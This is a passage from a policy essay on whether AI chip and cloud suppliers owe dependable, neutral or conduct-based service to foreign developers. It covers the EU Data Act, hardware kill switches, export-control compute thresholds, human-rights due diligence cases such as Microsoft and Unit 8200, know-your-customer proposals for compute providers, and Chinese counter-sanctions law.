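Customers in the European Union have stronger rights to switch providers. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, requires cloud companies to remove contractual, commercial and technical barriers to switching (Computer Weekly, 2025). Customers must be able to see the contract before signing, and it must set out their switching rights in writing (Google Cloud's *EU Data Act* reproduces the relevant article of the Act).

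The provider can require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *EU Data Act Cloud and Edge Computing Services* (2026), a law firm's guide. The provider can take up to seven months if a faster move isn't technically feasible, and the customer can ask for longer. After the move, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching at all.

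The Data Act also limits what providers can charge customers who use two clouds at once. Google made those data transfers free, Microsoft charges at cost, and AWS offers reduced rates on request, according to TechRepublic's *Google Cloud Launches Free Multicloud Transfers Amid EU Data Act*.

The act mainly protects customers who choose to leave and doesn't generally prevent a provider from ending the service. It does indicate how long an orderly move takes. European lawmakers thought an ordinary customer could move in about three months, including notice, but that a difficult move could take much longer. An AI developer that needs thousands of scarce chips in a new data center is likely to be a difficult case.

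### The duty not to hide controls in a product

A supplier can also fail a customer by selling it a product that the customer doesn't fully control. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips. Within days, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a denial, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

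NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain such controls and argues that they never should. The main reason it gives is security. If officials can switch off a chip, hackers may learn to do it too, and Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centers.

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip to encrypt phone calls while keeping a copy of each key for investigators. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found that the part of the system that identified the key relied on a 16-bit check, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try values until a false one passed, then make encrypted calls that investigators couldn't decode.

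Reber's other reason is consent. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. But some American car lenders install devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower misses payments, and borrowers sign agreements allowing this. Most people would object much more to a device the buyer knew nothing about.

The consent argument therefore rules out secret controls but allows ones that the customer has accepted. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. TSMC appears to know about this and want it, so ASML isn't deceiving its customer. The location tracking that Congress may require would not breach this duty either if suppliers told their customers about it. The security argument applies to disclosed controls too, but how strong it is depends on how well engineers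 build them.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to assure Chinese buyers that its chips contain no hidden controls. Still, the duty to leave out such controls is the easiest part of the view to accept, because a supplier can meet it even if it refuses to serve any developer in a rival state. Proving compliance is harder, because a customer can't see inside a chip with billions of transistors. Nvidia's promise is therefore more credible if outside experts can test its chips for hidden controls.

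### A Malaysian data center without a license

Suppose a company in Malaysia owns 4,000 H100s and rents 1,500 of them to a Chinese developer that runs a translation service. Their aggregate total processing performance (TPP) is

1,500 × 15,832 = 23,748,000,

almost twice the 12,000,000 that the November rule allows without a license. The operator was already providing this access, so it has 90 days to get a license. It applies in December, but by February 17, 2027 the US government hasn't answered.

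If the operator copied AWS's standard terms, it could end the contract that day, refuse the developer time to retrieve its data, and pay no damages. (AWS's Malaysian contracts send disputes to three arbitrators in Singapore.) Someone who believes in dependable service would say the operator owes the developer much more, and should have provided most of it before February.

The rule came out on November 16, and the operator should have warned the developer that week that the service might have to stop. The operator had a reason to stay quiet, since the developer might leave early and stop paying. Under AWS's 30-day standard, the operator could have waited until January 18, and the developer would have lost two months it could have spent looking for other chips.

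A developer that is losing its cloud service needs time to move its data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move it in under half an hour, but would take 46 days to move 5 petabytes of other data. With no warning, the developer could save its model but might lose much of the rest. The operator should keep the files available after the deadline if it lawfully can. Ordinary storage servers don't contain advanced chips, so keeping the files available probably doesn't require a license, though the operator should ask a lawyer.

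On this view, the operator owes the developer whatever service is still legal. It can go on renting the developer 757 H100s, the most that stay under the threshold, if no other Chinese customer is using up the same allowance. That is 19% of the data center, well below the 50% at which the older control applies. About half the chips would keep the translation service running for some of its users.

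The operator should refund any money the developer has paid for months it won't get. Malaysia's Contracts Act generally requires a party to give back what it received under a contract that has become void, although lawyers could argue about whether an American rule makes a Malaysian contract void. Chips are scarce, so the operator can probably rent the other 743 to someone else quickly and afford the refund.

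The operator should treat Chinese customers the same as its other customers. If another Chinese customer rents 50 chips and the total stays below the limit, the operator should not drop that customer to avoid paperwork. It also should not raise the translation company's price because the company is desperate.

The operator doesn't owe the developer all 1,500 chips after the deadline, though a strict defender of neutrality might object that a Malaysian company has no duty to put American law ahead of its customer. The operator bought chips that came with American conditions, and if it breaks those conditions it may lose access to new chips and technical support, which the customers who rent its other 2,500 chips also rely on. For the same reason, it should refuse to help the developer hide behind a front company.

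Most of this would cost the operator little, and none of it weakens the American rule. A government trying to limit a rival developer's compute gains nothing if the developer also loses its files and deposit.

### Whether even treatment helps an aggressor

Treating two sides alike can help the stronger or more aggressive one. In 1991 the United Nations banned arms deliveries to every part of Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment, so the ban hurt the Bosnian government they were fighting far more than it hurt them. A supplier that serves everyone equally can do similar harm. If one state is preparing to attack another, compute that both can rent may help the attacker more, because it has chosen the time and knows what it needs.

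Smith's answer was to separate defense from attack. In November 2017 he compared technology companies to the volunteers who treated the wounded from both sides after the Battle of Solferino in 1859 (CyberScoop's *Microsoft’s Smith adds ‘cyber Red Cross’ to his ‘digital Geneva Convention’ call*). By that standard, Microsoft could help Ukraine after Russia's invasion and remain neutral, provided it would also protect a Russian hospital from hackers. It moved Ukrainian government data to safety and helped defend the country against cyberattacks. By April 2026 it had given more than $600 million in technology, security and financial help, according to Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel. But it also suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, which is harder to reconcile with neutrality.

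The comparison with medics works well for security patches, which are much like bandages. It works less well for compute, because medics don't supply weapons and compute can have military uses. The same 1,500 chips could be used to translate restaurant menus or intercepted radio messages. Smith's answer therefore supports a duty to protect existing customers and do them no hidden harm, but it gives little support to a duty to keep supplying them.

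The older law of neutrality fits the problem more closely. A 1907 Hague Convention allows a neutral country to let countries at war use its telegraph cables, including privately owned ones, but requires the country and the cable companies to apply any restrictions equally to both sides. The drafters accepted that this would sometimes help an aggressor, because a neutral country that judged each war on its merits would soon be drawn into one. That reasoning suits Nvidia much less than it suits a supplier in a neutral country, since the United States is one of the rivals.

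A defender of even treatment can also say that it means applying the same rules to everyone, which doesn't require serving everyone. A cloud company that would close an American customer's account for breaking into hospital networks can close a Chinese customer's account for the same thing. This deals with a developer that takes part in an attack, but not with a law-abiding developer whose government does wrong. The supplier would keep serving that developer, and the government could use the developer's taxes or take over its models.

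Once a war begins, sanctions often determine whether a supplier can keep serving customers in the states involved. The risk of helping an attack is greatest before that, when a government may be arming but other states have not yet restricted trade with it. A supplier that stays neutral during this period accepts some of that risk to avoid abandoning customers who have no part in an attack. How much risk it should accept depends on how much its compute would add to the attack, and a supplier can't take that into account if it promises service to every customer in advance.

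## The view that access should depend on a developer's conduct, not its nationality

A supplier that held this view would rent chips to a careful developer in Shanghai and turn away a reckless one in San Francisco. It would have to decide in advance what conduct it wouldn't accept, and then find out how its customers behave.

Human rights advocates and AI safety researchers hold versions of this view, and both groups think the supplier's main duty is to the people who would get hurt. The advocates mostly worry about harm that customers are doing now, such as spying on a minority. The researchers mostly worry about models that could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and they want anyone who trains such a model to meet safety conditions first.

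### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a supplier

In 2011 the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Many large companies, including Microsoft, have promised to follow them, although they aren't a treaty. They apply to every business in every country, whatever that country's government does. A company can't offset harm by doing good elsewhere, so a chip designer that supplies a hospital in Xinjiang is still responsible for what it sells to the police there.

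A company's obligations depend on how it is involved in a harm. It *causes* harm if its own actions do the damage. A cloud company that searched its customers' files for dissidents and gave their names to the police would cause harm, and would have to stop. A company *contributes* to harm if it helps someone else do the damage. A chip designer would contribute if its engineers helped a police force tune cameras to pick out Uyghur faces. It would have to stop helping and then use whatever influence it has to reduce the remaining harm.

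A company can also be *directly linked* to harm that it did nothing to bring about. Suppose a designer sells ordinary chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a company that later supplies the police. The designer should use its leverage, its ability to change what the wrongdoer does. If it has none, it should try to get some, perhaps by offering incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, but only after asking whether leaving would itself hurt people. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change.

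The principles give a company more time if a relationship is "crucial", meaning that it provides something essential the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. That definition fits a developer's dependence on its chip supplier much better than the supplier's dependence on the developer. Nvidia could hardly use it to defend sales that brought in 2% of its revenue.

The principles don't specify how much help turns a link into a contribution. They cite the usual standard for aiding and abetting in international criminal law, which is knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime. Selling an off-the-shelf chip to a stranger falls far short of that standard, while customizing a system for a police force the supplier knows to be abusive comes much closer to meeting it.

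### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On August 6, 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. People in the unit talked of collecting "a million calls an hour", according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. Three sources from the unit said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and justify arrests.

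Seven weeks later, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and he said the company had applied this principle "in every country around the world". Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. It kept providing the ministry with other services and gave officials a chance to show that they had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

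If Unit 8200 had only rented storage, Microsoft would only have been linked to the surveillance and could have tried persuasion first. But the Guardian also reported that Microsoft's engineers in Israel had worked with the unit to build a separate, more secure part of Azure. If so, Microsoft contributed to the surveillance and had to end its part, even if the surveillance continued without it.

The surveillance may well have continued. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that some defense computing had recently moved to Amazon and Google. The digital rights group EFF asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises and got no substantive answer.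 The unit would have found it much harder to continue if Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all enforced the same ban.

Microsoft also had to learn from journalists what its customer was doing. An earlier internal review had cleared the company, which IHRB attributes partly to the best-informed staff being the least forthcoming with reviewers. The second review relied on business records because Microsoft had promised not to read customers' files. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that this left unclear what the unit had stored and how it had used the data.

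So the company enforced its rule against a customer whose members were willing to talk to reporters. Fewer people inside a Chinese security agency are likely to do that, so a supplier that acts only on press reports will end up stricter with open societies than with closed ones. But Israel is an American ally, and a company that has cut off an ally's intelligence unit over mass surveillance can refuse Chinese police for the same reason without being easily accused of judging by nationality.

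### American chips in Chinese surveillance

The Associated Press (2025) found that American companies sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over 25 years. Chinese authorities used some of it to track and grade almost the entire Uyghur population of Xinjiang during a campaign of mass detention. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras, and stopped when the US government imposed sanctions. According to the Associated Press, Nvidia posted on WeChat in 2022 that two other companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and software that identifies people by their walk.

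Nvidia has said it doesn't make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police (Tibetan Review, *Super-surveillance state China largely the work of US tech companies*, 2025). That would be a good answer if Nvidia had only sold chips on the open market. Working with a camera company to add AI to its products looks more like contributing to surveillance, and a supplier that advertises a customer's gait-recognition software can't say it didn't know about the software.

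IBM banned sales to particular users instead of the whole country. It says it has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, according to Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. But Landasoft, a former IBM sales agent, copied IBM's policing software and used it as the basis for a system that tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. IBM says it ended relations with Landasoft in 2014. Banning sales to certain users does little to control a product once others have it, and chip designers face the same problem.

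The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) reports that Nvidia's website lists more than 120 partners in China, and that at least 23 of them have won bids since 2022 to supply institutions that the United States put on the Entity List for military ties. One customer was a unit of the Chinese army. The average contract was worth only about $250,000. Some of the tenders asked for Nvidia products, but the procurement records don't establish that every deal included them. Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network and that joining doesn't mean receiving chips.

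Nvidia can't investigate every company that might resell a server. The Guiding Principles advise businesses with a large number of relationships to start where the risk of harm is greatest. A partner that bids to supply a military university is an obvious place to start. The Wire China found such bids by comparing Nvidia's own directory with a database of procurement records.

### Cisco v. Doe

In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American network equipment maker Cisco. They alleged that it had helped build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system, knowing that the police would use it to find and torture believers. They also alleged that Cisco had developed features specifically for identifying and interrogating Falun Gong members (Wang, *U.S. Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options*, 2026). If that is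 true, Cisco clearly contributed to the persecution. In a 2008 presentation Cisco claimed that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web, according to the Associated Press (*Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, 2026). Cisco denies the allegations.

The plaintiffs suing Cisco relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law, and on the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. A judge dismissed the case in 2014, an appeals court revived it in 2023, and the Supreme Court ended it on June 23, 2026. The justices held 6 to 3 that courts can't create new rights to sue over violations of international law, so the 1789 statute doesn't allow suits for aiding and abetting such violations (AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped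 China pursue Falun Gong*). They also held 8 to 1 that the 1991 act doesn't allow suits for aiding and abetting torture. They didn't decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

The ruling has largely closed American federal courts to such claims, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026). Suppliers may still face legal action in other countries. In 2021 French investigating judges charged the surveillance company Amesys with complicity in torture over a system it had sold to Libya under Muammar Gaddafi. The Guiding Principles treat a company's responsibility as separate from its legal liability, so on this view Cisco would still owe the same duties to people in China, even though they have lost a way to enforce those duties.

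### How a cloud could check for dangerous training

AI safety researchers want suppliers to notice dangerous projects before they hurt anyone. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies vet their largest AI customers much as banks vet theirs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) added other tasks, such as protecting models against theft and stopping customers who break the rules. Few companies can rent out enough chips to train a leading model, so a government could monitor most such training by regulating a handful of companies. The researchers also want the rules to cover companies that train models in their own data centers.

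The cloud first has to pick out the customers who matter. It can estimate how much computing a customer has done:

**Operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The cloud already knows the other three numbers, because it bills by chip and by hour. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. Each can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 60 days is about 5.18 million seconds, so at full speed they would do

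20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 5.18 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations.

At full utilization, the customer's chips would perform just over 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold that the Biden administration chose in 2023. At 34% utilization, the figure Heim and colleagues use, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. From the customer's bill, the cloud provider can therefore calculate only an upper limit on the computing done, and it needs more information to know the actual amount. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks before the customer reaches it.

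A customer near the threshold would have to name its directors and owners and describe what the compute is for. The cloud provider would check these details against official registries and keep records, which investigators could use if a model later caused harm.

Next, the cloud provider would check the customer's claims about its work. Training and inference put different loads on the chips and the network between them, so the provider can probably tell a large training run from a chatbot service without reading any files. It can't tell what data the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. For that, Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip proves one fact about a job without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for AI training.

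If a customer breaks the rules, the cloud provider can slow its work, pause it or close the account, even halfway through a training run. This is the main advantage over controlling chip sales. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers partly for this reason. They thought a ban would push those customers toward Chinese suppliers, where the United States could not see their work.

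### What has become law or practice

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made cloud providers identify any customer, American or foreign, that rented enough compute to train a very large model, and be able to shut that customer down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law, SB 53, use compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but they put the duties on developers.

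Identity checks became law mainly through export controls, in the 2026 US rules on H200 chips and remote access. The checks are mostly for links to rival states. A data center operator that has ruled those out doesn't have to check whether the customer's model is dangerous. The exemption for recommender systems is one of the few provisions that depend more on how the chips are used than on the user's nationality.

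Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, wants Washington to examine who ultimately uses the computing power "and for what purpose" (Financial Express' *Over $3 billion in China AI projects linked to restricted Nvidia processors*). American policy has made much more progress on examining who the users are than on examining their purposes.

Cloud providers already keep most of the necessary records for billing and close accounts that breach their terms, but they might not look very hard for dangerous customers unless a regulator can punish them. Egan and Heim note that American banks mostly ignored their duty to report large transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston brought a sharp rise in reports.

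### Microsoft's conditions for G42

The best-known attempt to supply compute conditionally involves G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List because of its ties to Chinese companies. Three months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Brad Smith joined G42's board.

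The investment came with a binding agreement that the two companies had worked out in consultation with both governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, check who its customers were, and keep Chinese companies from training models on Microsoft's technology. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties if G42 broke its promises and could enforce them through arbitration in London, outside the Emirates' courts.

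Microsoft then got US licenses to put advanced chips in its own data centers in the Emirates. By November 2025 these covered the equivalent of 81,900 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992. Measured by TPP, that is

81,900 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 25,800 H100s.

G42's case suggests that a supplier can change a customer's behavior when it has something the customer badly wants. It is weaker evidence that access can depend on conduct instead of nationality, because G42 earned its access largely by breaking with China, which a Chinese developer could hardly do.

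The arrangement also relies on Microsoft to police a company it partly owns, and Microsoft would lose money if it found a serious breach. The companies announced the agreement without publishing its text, so outsiders can't easily check whether G42 has complied. The US government had more power than Microsoft throughout, because it could refuse the licenses.

### Proposals for international limits on compute

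Some people want governments to set the conditions together. Egan and Heim report that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards. The same year, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Members would restrict trade in AI products and inputs with countries that failed to meet it. Heim and colleagues call this a "club approach" and warn that it works only while the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips.

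The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need

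10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

to reach the limit, or two years, so people could keep small clusters without being able to train a large model in secret.

Under Suleyman's plan, a supplier would serve a Chinese developer that met the standards, whereas under the institute's draft it would refuse to support a very large training run for anyone, including American developers. States have not adopted either plan. The draft would require far more of them, but it would treat the United States and China alike, and Beijing might find that easier to accept than a standard written in Washington.

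### Who would set the standard

Microsoft wrote the ban that it enforced against Unit 8200 and decided that the unit's use of Azure called for action. Microsoft also sells AI models, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust it to judge the developer's safety practices.

The United States and China were both members of the Human Rights Council when it endorsed the Guiding Principles without a vote, so there is at least an agreed text on human rights. No agreed text on AI safety is as specific. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which described the risks of advanced AI but set no limits that a cloud provider could enforce.

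Egan and Heim take as their model the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members write its 40 recommendations, which include customer checks, into their own laws. China has been a member since 2007, so rival states can follow common rules about customers. But Heim and colleagues caution that, while most states want to stop terrorists from moving money, some might loosen their AI rules to attract business.

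Until states agree, a supplier can make its own conditions fairer by publishing them in advance and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. Microsoft published its terms and let Israeli officials respond, but it made the final decision itself.

### Whether a rival would accept inspection by a foreign company

A developer that lets a foreign cloud provider inspect its work has to worry about who else will see the results. Heim and colleagues point to China's intelligence law and note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign surveillance powers to get data from at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. American developers would be just as reluctant to let Alibaba inspect their training runs.

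How serious this is depends on what the cloud provider inspects. The provider already knows how many chips a developer rents and for how long, so checking the amount of compute reveals little more. Checks on training data or safety tests are far more intrusive, and confidential computing would have to work well before a rival accepted them.

Heim and colleagues also suggest that cloud providers could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would then share some of the information. This would achieve little between the United States and China, because each government would have to believe the other's account. International inspectors might work better, like the staff the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear plants, whom a government can accept more easily than employees of a foreign competitor.

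Even then, a Chinese developer would agree to inspection only if foreign compute were worth the trouble. One that could get enough chips at home would probably decline.

### Whether home developers would face the same conditions

Biden's order required cloud providers to report on foreign customers but let American developers report on themselves. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the providers' checks to American developers, since a model trained in California can be as dangerous as one trained in Hangzhou. A supplier that investigates only foreign customers is still treating customers differently because of their nationality, even if it gives another reason.

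Commercial ties make it difficult to judge developers by their conduct. Google trains models in its own data centers, Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider and a developer this closely tied have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They call for outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves.

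The home government may also reject conditions. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "any lawful use" of its models. Dario Amodei refused because he wanted to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect shut it out of military contracts until a court temporarily blocked the decision, according to IHRB. Anthropic supplied a model, not chips, but a cloud company that set similar terms for the Pentagon could expect similar treatment.

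A defender of conduct rules can answer that a ban on mass surveillance protects Palestinians or Uyghurs even if an American agency escapes it. That is a good reply on human rights, where each refusal to supply a developer may spare someone, but it is weaker for limits on training, because China is unlikely to hold its developers to a limit that American developers ignore.

### Good conduct under a government that can compel companies

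Amodei argues for refusal because China's government could coerce even well-behaved developers. A developer might pass every check, train its model and then have to hand it to the army.

Egan and Heim treat nationality as a reason for closer scrutiny. Their list of warning signs includes owners, directors or large data transfers with strong links to a "country of concern", and a cloud provider would report such customers to the government without necessarily refusing them. That is milder than a ban, but a Chinese developer with a clean record would still face suspicion that an American one would not.

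A cloud also can't take back a model once the customer has downloaded it. A supplier worried about this danger might freely serve Chinese developers for inference and small experiments but refuse the very large training runs, which produce the models a government would most want to seize. The November 2026 rule has a somewhat similar effect, since it lets a Chinese developer rent 757 H100s abroad without a license, but not thousands. But the supplier's limit would be based on conduct only if it rose for a developer that had shown it could keep its models out of the army's hands, and it is hard to see how a company in China could prove this.

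## Can a supplier be neutral when governments give opposite orders?

A supplier that does business in two countries has to follow the laws of both, and sometimes one country forbids what the other requires. Nvidia has had this problem since 2022, largely because of a promise it made to China in 2020.

### Nvidia's promise to keep supplying China

In 2020 Nvidia needed China's approval for its $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, which made the equipment that links chips in a data center. China's market regulator found that Nvidia already had at least 95% of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators, the type of chip most used for AI. It worried that the combined company could make customers buy both kinds of product together, so it approved the deal on seven conditions. According to *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, Nvidia had to keep supplying customers on fair,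 reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and let them build up stocks for up to a year. The regulator had never imposed a stockpiling condition before. Akin Gump thought the regulator wanted to protect customers in case Washington tightened its export controls.

In 2022, Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers that stayed within the limits. Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reports that China's market regulator announced in September 2025 that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law and the regulator's 2020 decision, which had conditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox. Nvidia told investors that the regulator objected to its compliance with US controls on the grounds that offering degraded products in China unfairly discriminated against customers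 there.

Caixin Global's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) estimated that the penalty could reach $2.9 billion. That is more than the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its best quarter under the H200 rule. The antitrust finding was preliminary, and in May 2026 Nvidia was still warning investors that a final finding could lead to fines or restrictions on its networking business.

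Nvidia promised steady service to Chinese customers to win China's approval for buying a valuable company, even though American controls were already tightening. It can say that it offered those customers the best chips it could lawfully sell them. But a supplier that makes such a promise takes on the risk that its own government will stop it from delivering.

Two of the seven conditions are confidential. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told the committee about a secret agreement not to move certain critical technology to the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party* says it is unclear whether the agreement is one of those conditions, what technology it covers or whether it still applies. If Moolenaar is right, Nvidia gave one government a commitment that the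 other didn't know about. Customers can't judge whether a supplier is neutral if it makes secret promises to governments.

### Who can sue a supplier for obeying a foreign ban

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets customers sue without waiting for a regulator to act. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to carry out, or help carry out, another country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organizations. A Chinese citizen or company harmed by a violation can ask a Chinese court to stop it and award damages, as Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) explains.

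China's Blocking Rules, also from 2021, let the commerce ministry prohibit people and companies in China from complying with a particular foreign measure, mainly one that stops Chinese companies from trading with third countries. The ministry issued its first such order in May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). A similar order about chips could prohibit Nvidia's Chinese subsidiary from applying an American ban, but it would not give the subsidiary any chips to sell.

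Chinese companies under US sanctions have had some success in court. In 2024 a Chinese engineering company finished $19.45 million of work on a ship for a foreign customer. Five days later the US Treasury sanctioned the company, and the customer refused to pay the remaining $11.86 million. The company got a court to seize the ship and then sued, in what the Nanjing Maritime Court (2026) calls the country's first civil case of this kind. The customer obtained an American license to pay, and the two sides settled within 39 days.

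The first judgment came from the Shanghai Maritime Court. A Singaporean shipping company had loaded electronics worth 4.99 million yuan for a Hong Kong company, then refused to deliver them in Panama because the Hong Kong company was on a foreign sanctions list. The court made the carrier and its Chinese affiliate pay for the goods in full, with interest. It held that Article 12 overrides whatever the contract says about sanctions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first court decision rejecting compliance with foreign sanctions as a defence*. China's Supreme People's Court published the decision as a model case in June 2026, so other courts will probably follow it.

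The carrier may not have been obeying any law. Squire Patton Boggs thinks the Hong Kong company may have been on the Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, neither of which would necessarily bar a Singaporean carrier from moving its cargo. The judgment is therefore especially a warning to suppliers that refuse Chinese customers when the law doesn't require it. If Nvidia stopped shipping chips that it had a license and a contract to deliver, it couldn't even argue in a Chinese court that the U.S. government had forced it to stop.

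European companies face a milder version of the same conflict. A 1996 EU regulation forbids them to comply with certain American sanctions, including some on Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, part of a group that earned about half its revenue in the United States, ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end such a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The court also made an exception for cases where keeping the customer would cost the company far too much, and the regulation lets companies apply for an exemption.

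Other Chinese cases are pending. Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks over about $40 million that the banks froze, although Haiyue was not under sanctions. The chip company Wingtech is suing its Dutch subsidiary, the chipmaker Nexperia. The US government put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 and later extended the restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. The Dutch government then took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, citing poor governance, and a Dutch court suspended its Chinese chief executive. China responded by stopping Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting some products, which alarmed European carmakers.

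Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan, about $1.18 billion, in damages. It also wants the Chinese court to order Nexperia to either get the Dutch measures lifted or hand over its subsidiaries. Nexperia can't make a Dutch minister or judge reverse the measures, so that order would punish it for something outside its control. Orrick thinks Wingtech may be using the case to force a negotiation.

### What a canceled rental could cost

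Article 12 could also apply to the American rule on remote access. Suppose that a Malaysian data center stops renting 743 H100s to a Chinese developer to stay under the rule's threshold, with a year left on the contract. If replacement chips cost the developer $1 more per chip-hour, its extra cost for the year is

743 × 8,760 hours × $1 ≈ $6.5 million.

The operator's contract might excuse it from paying anything when a government order interrupts service. After the Shanghai judgment, it can't count on a Chinese court to enforce that clause. The operator could argue that the American rule covers more than 20 countries and so isn't discriminatory, but the Chinese government has already condemned the rule.

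Even if the developer won, it might not be able to collect. In the Nanjing case the court had a ship to seize, and Haiyue is suing subsidiaries with business in China. A Malaysian company with no property in China could ignore the judgment unless a Malaysian court agreed to enforce it. Nvidia would find it harder to ignore a judgment because it has staff and customers in China.

A supplier can sometimes satisfy both governments by obeying the American ban and compensating the Chinese customer for the loss. Orrick describes the law as working largely this way. Having to pay compensation gives suppliers a reason to warn customers early and help them find other chips, since both reduce the loss. Compensation doesn't help a developer that can't find other chips at any price.

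### When one government wants checks that the other restricts

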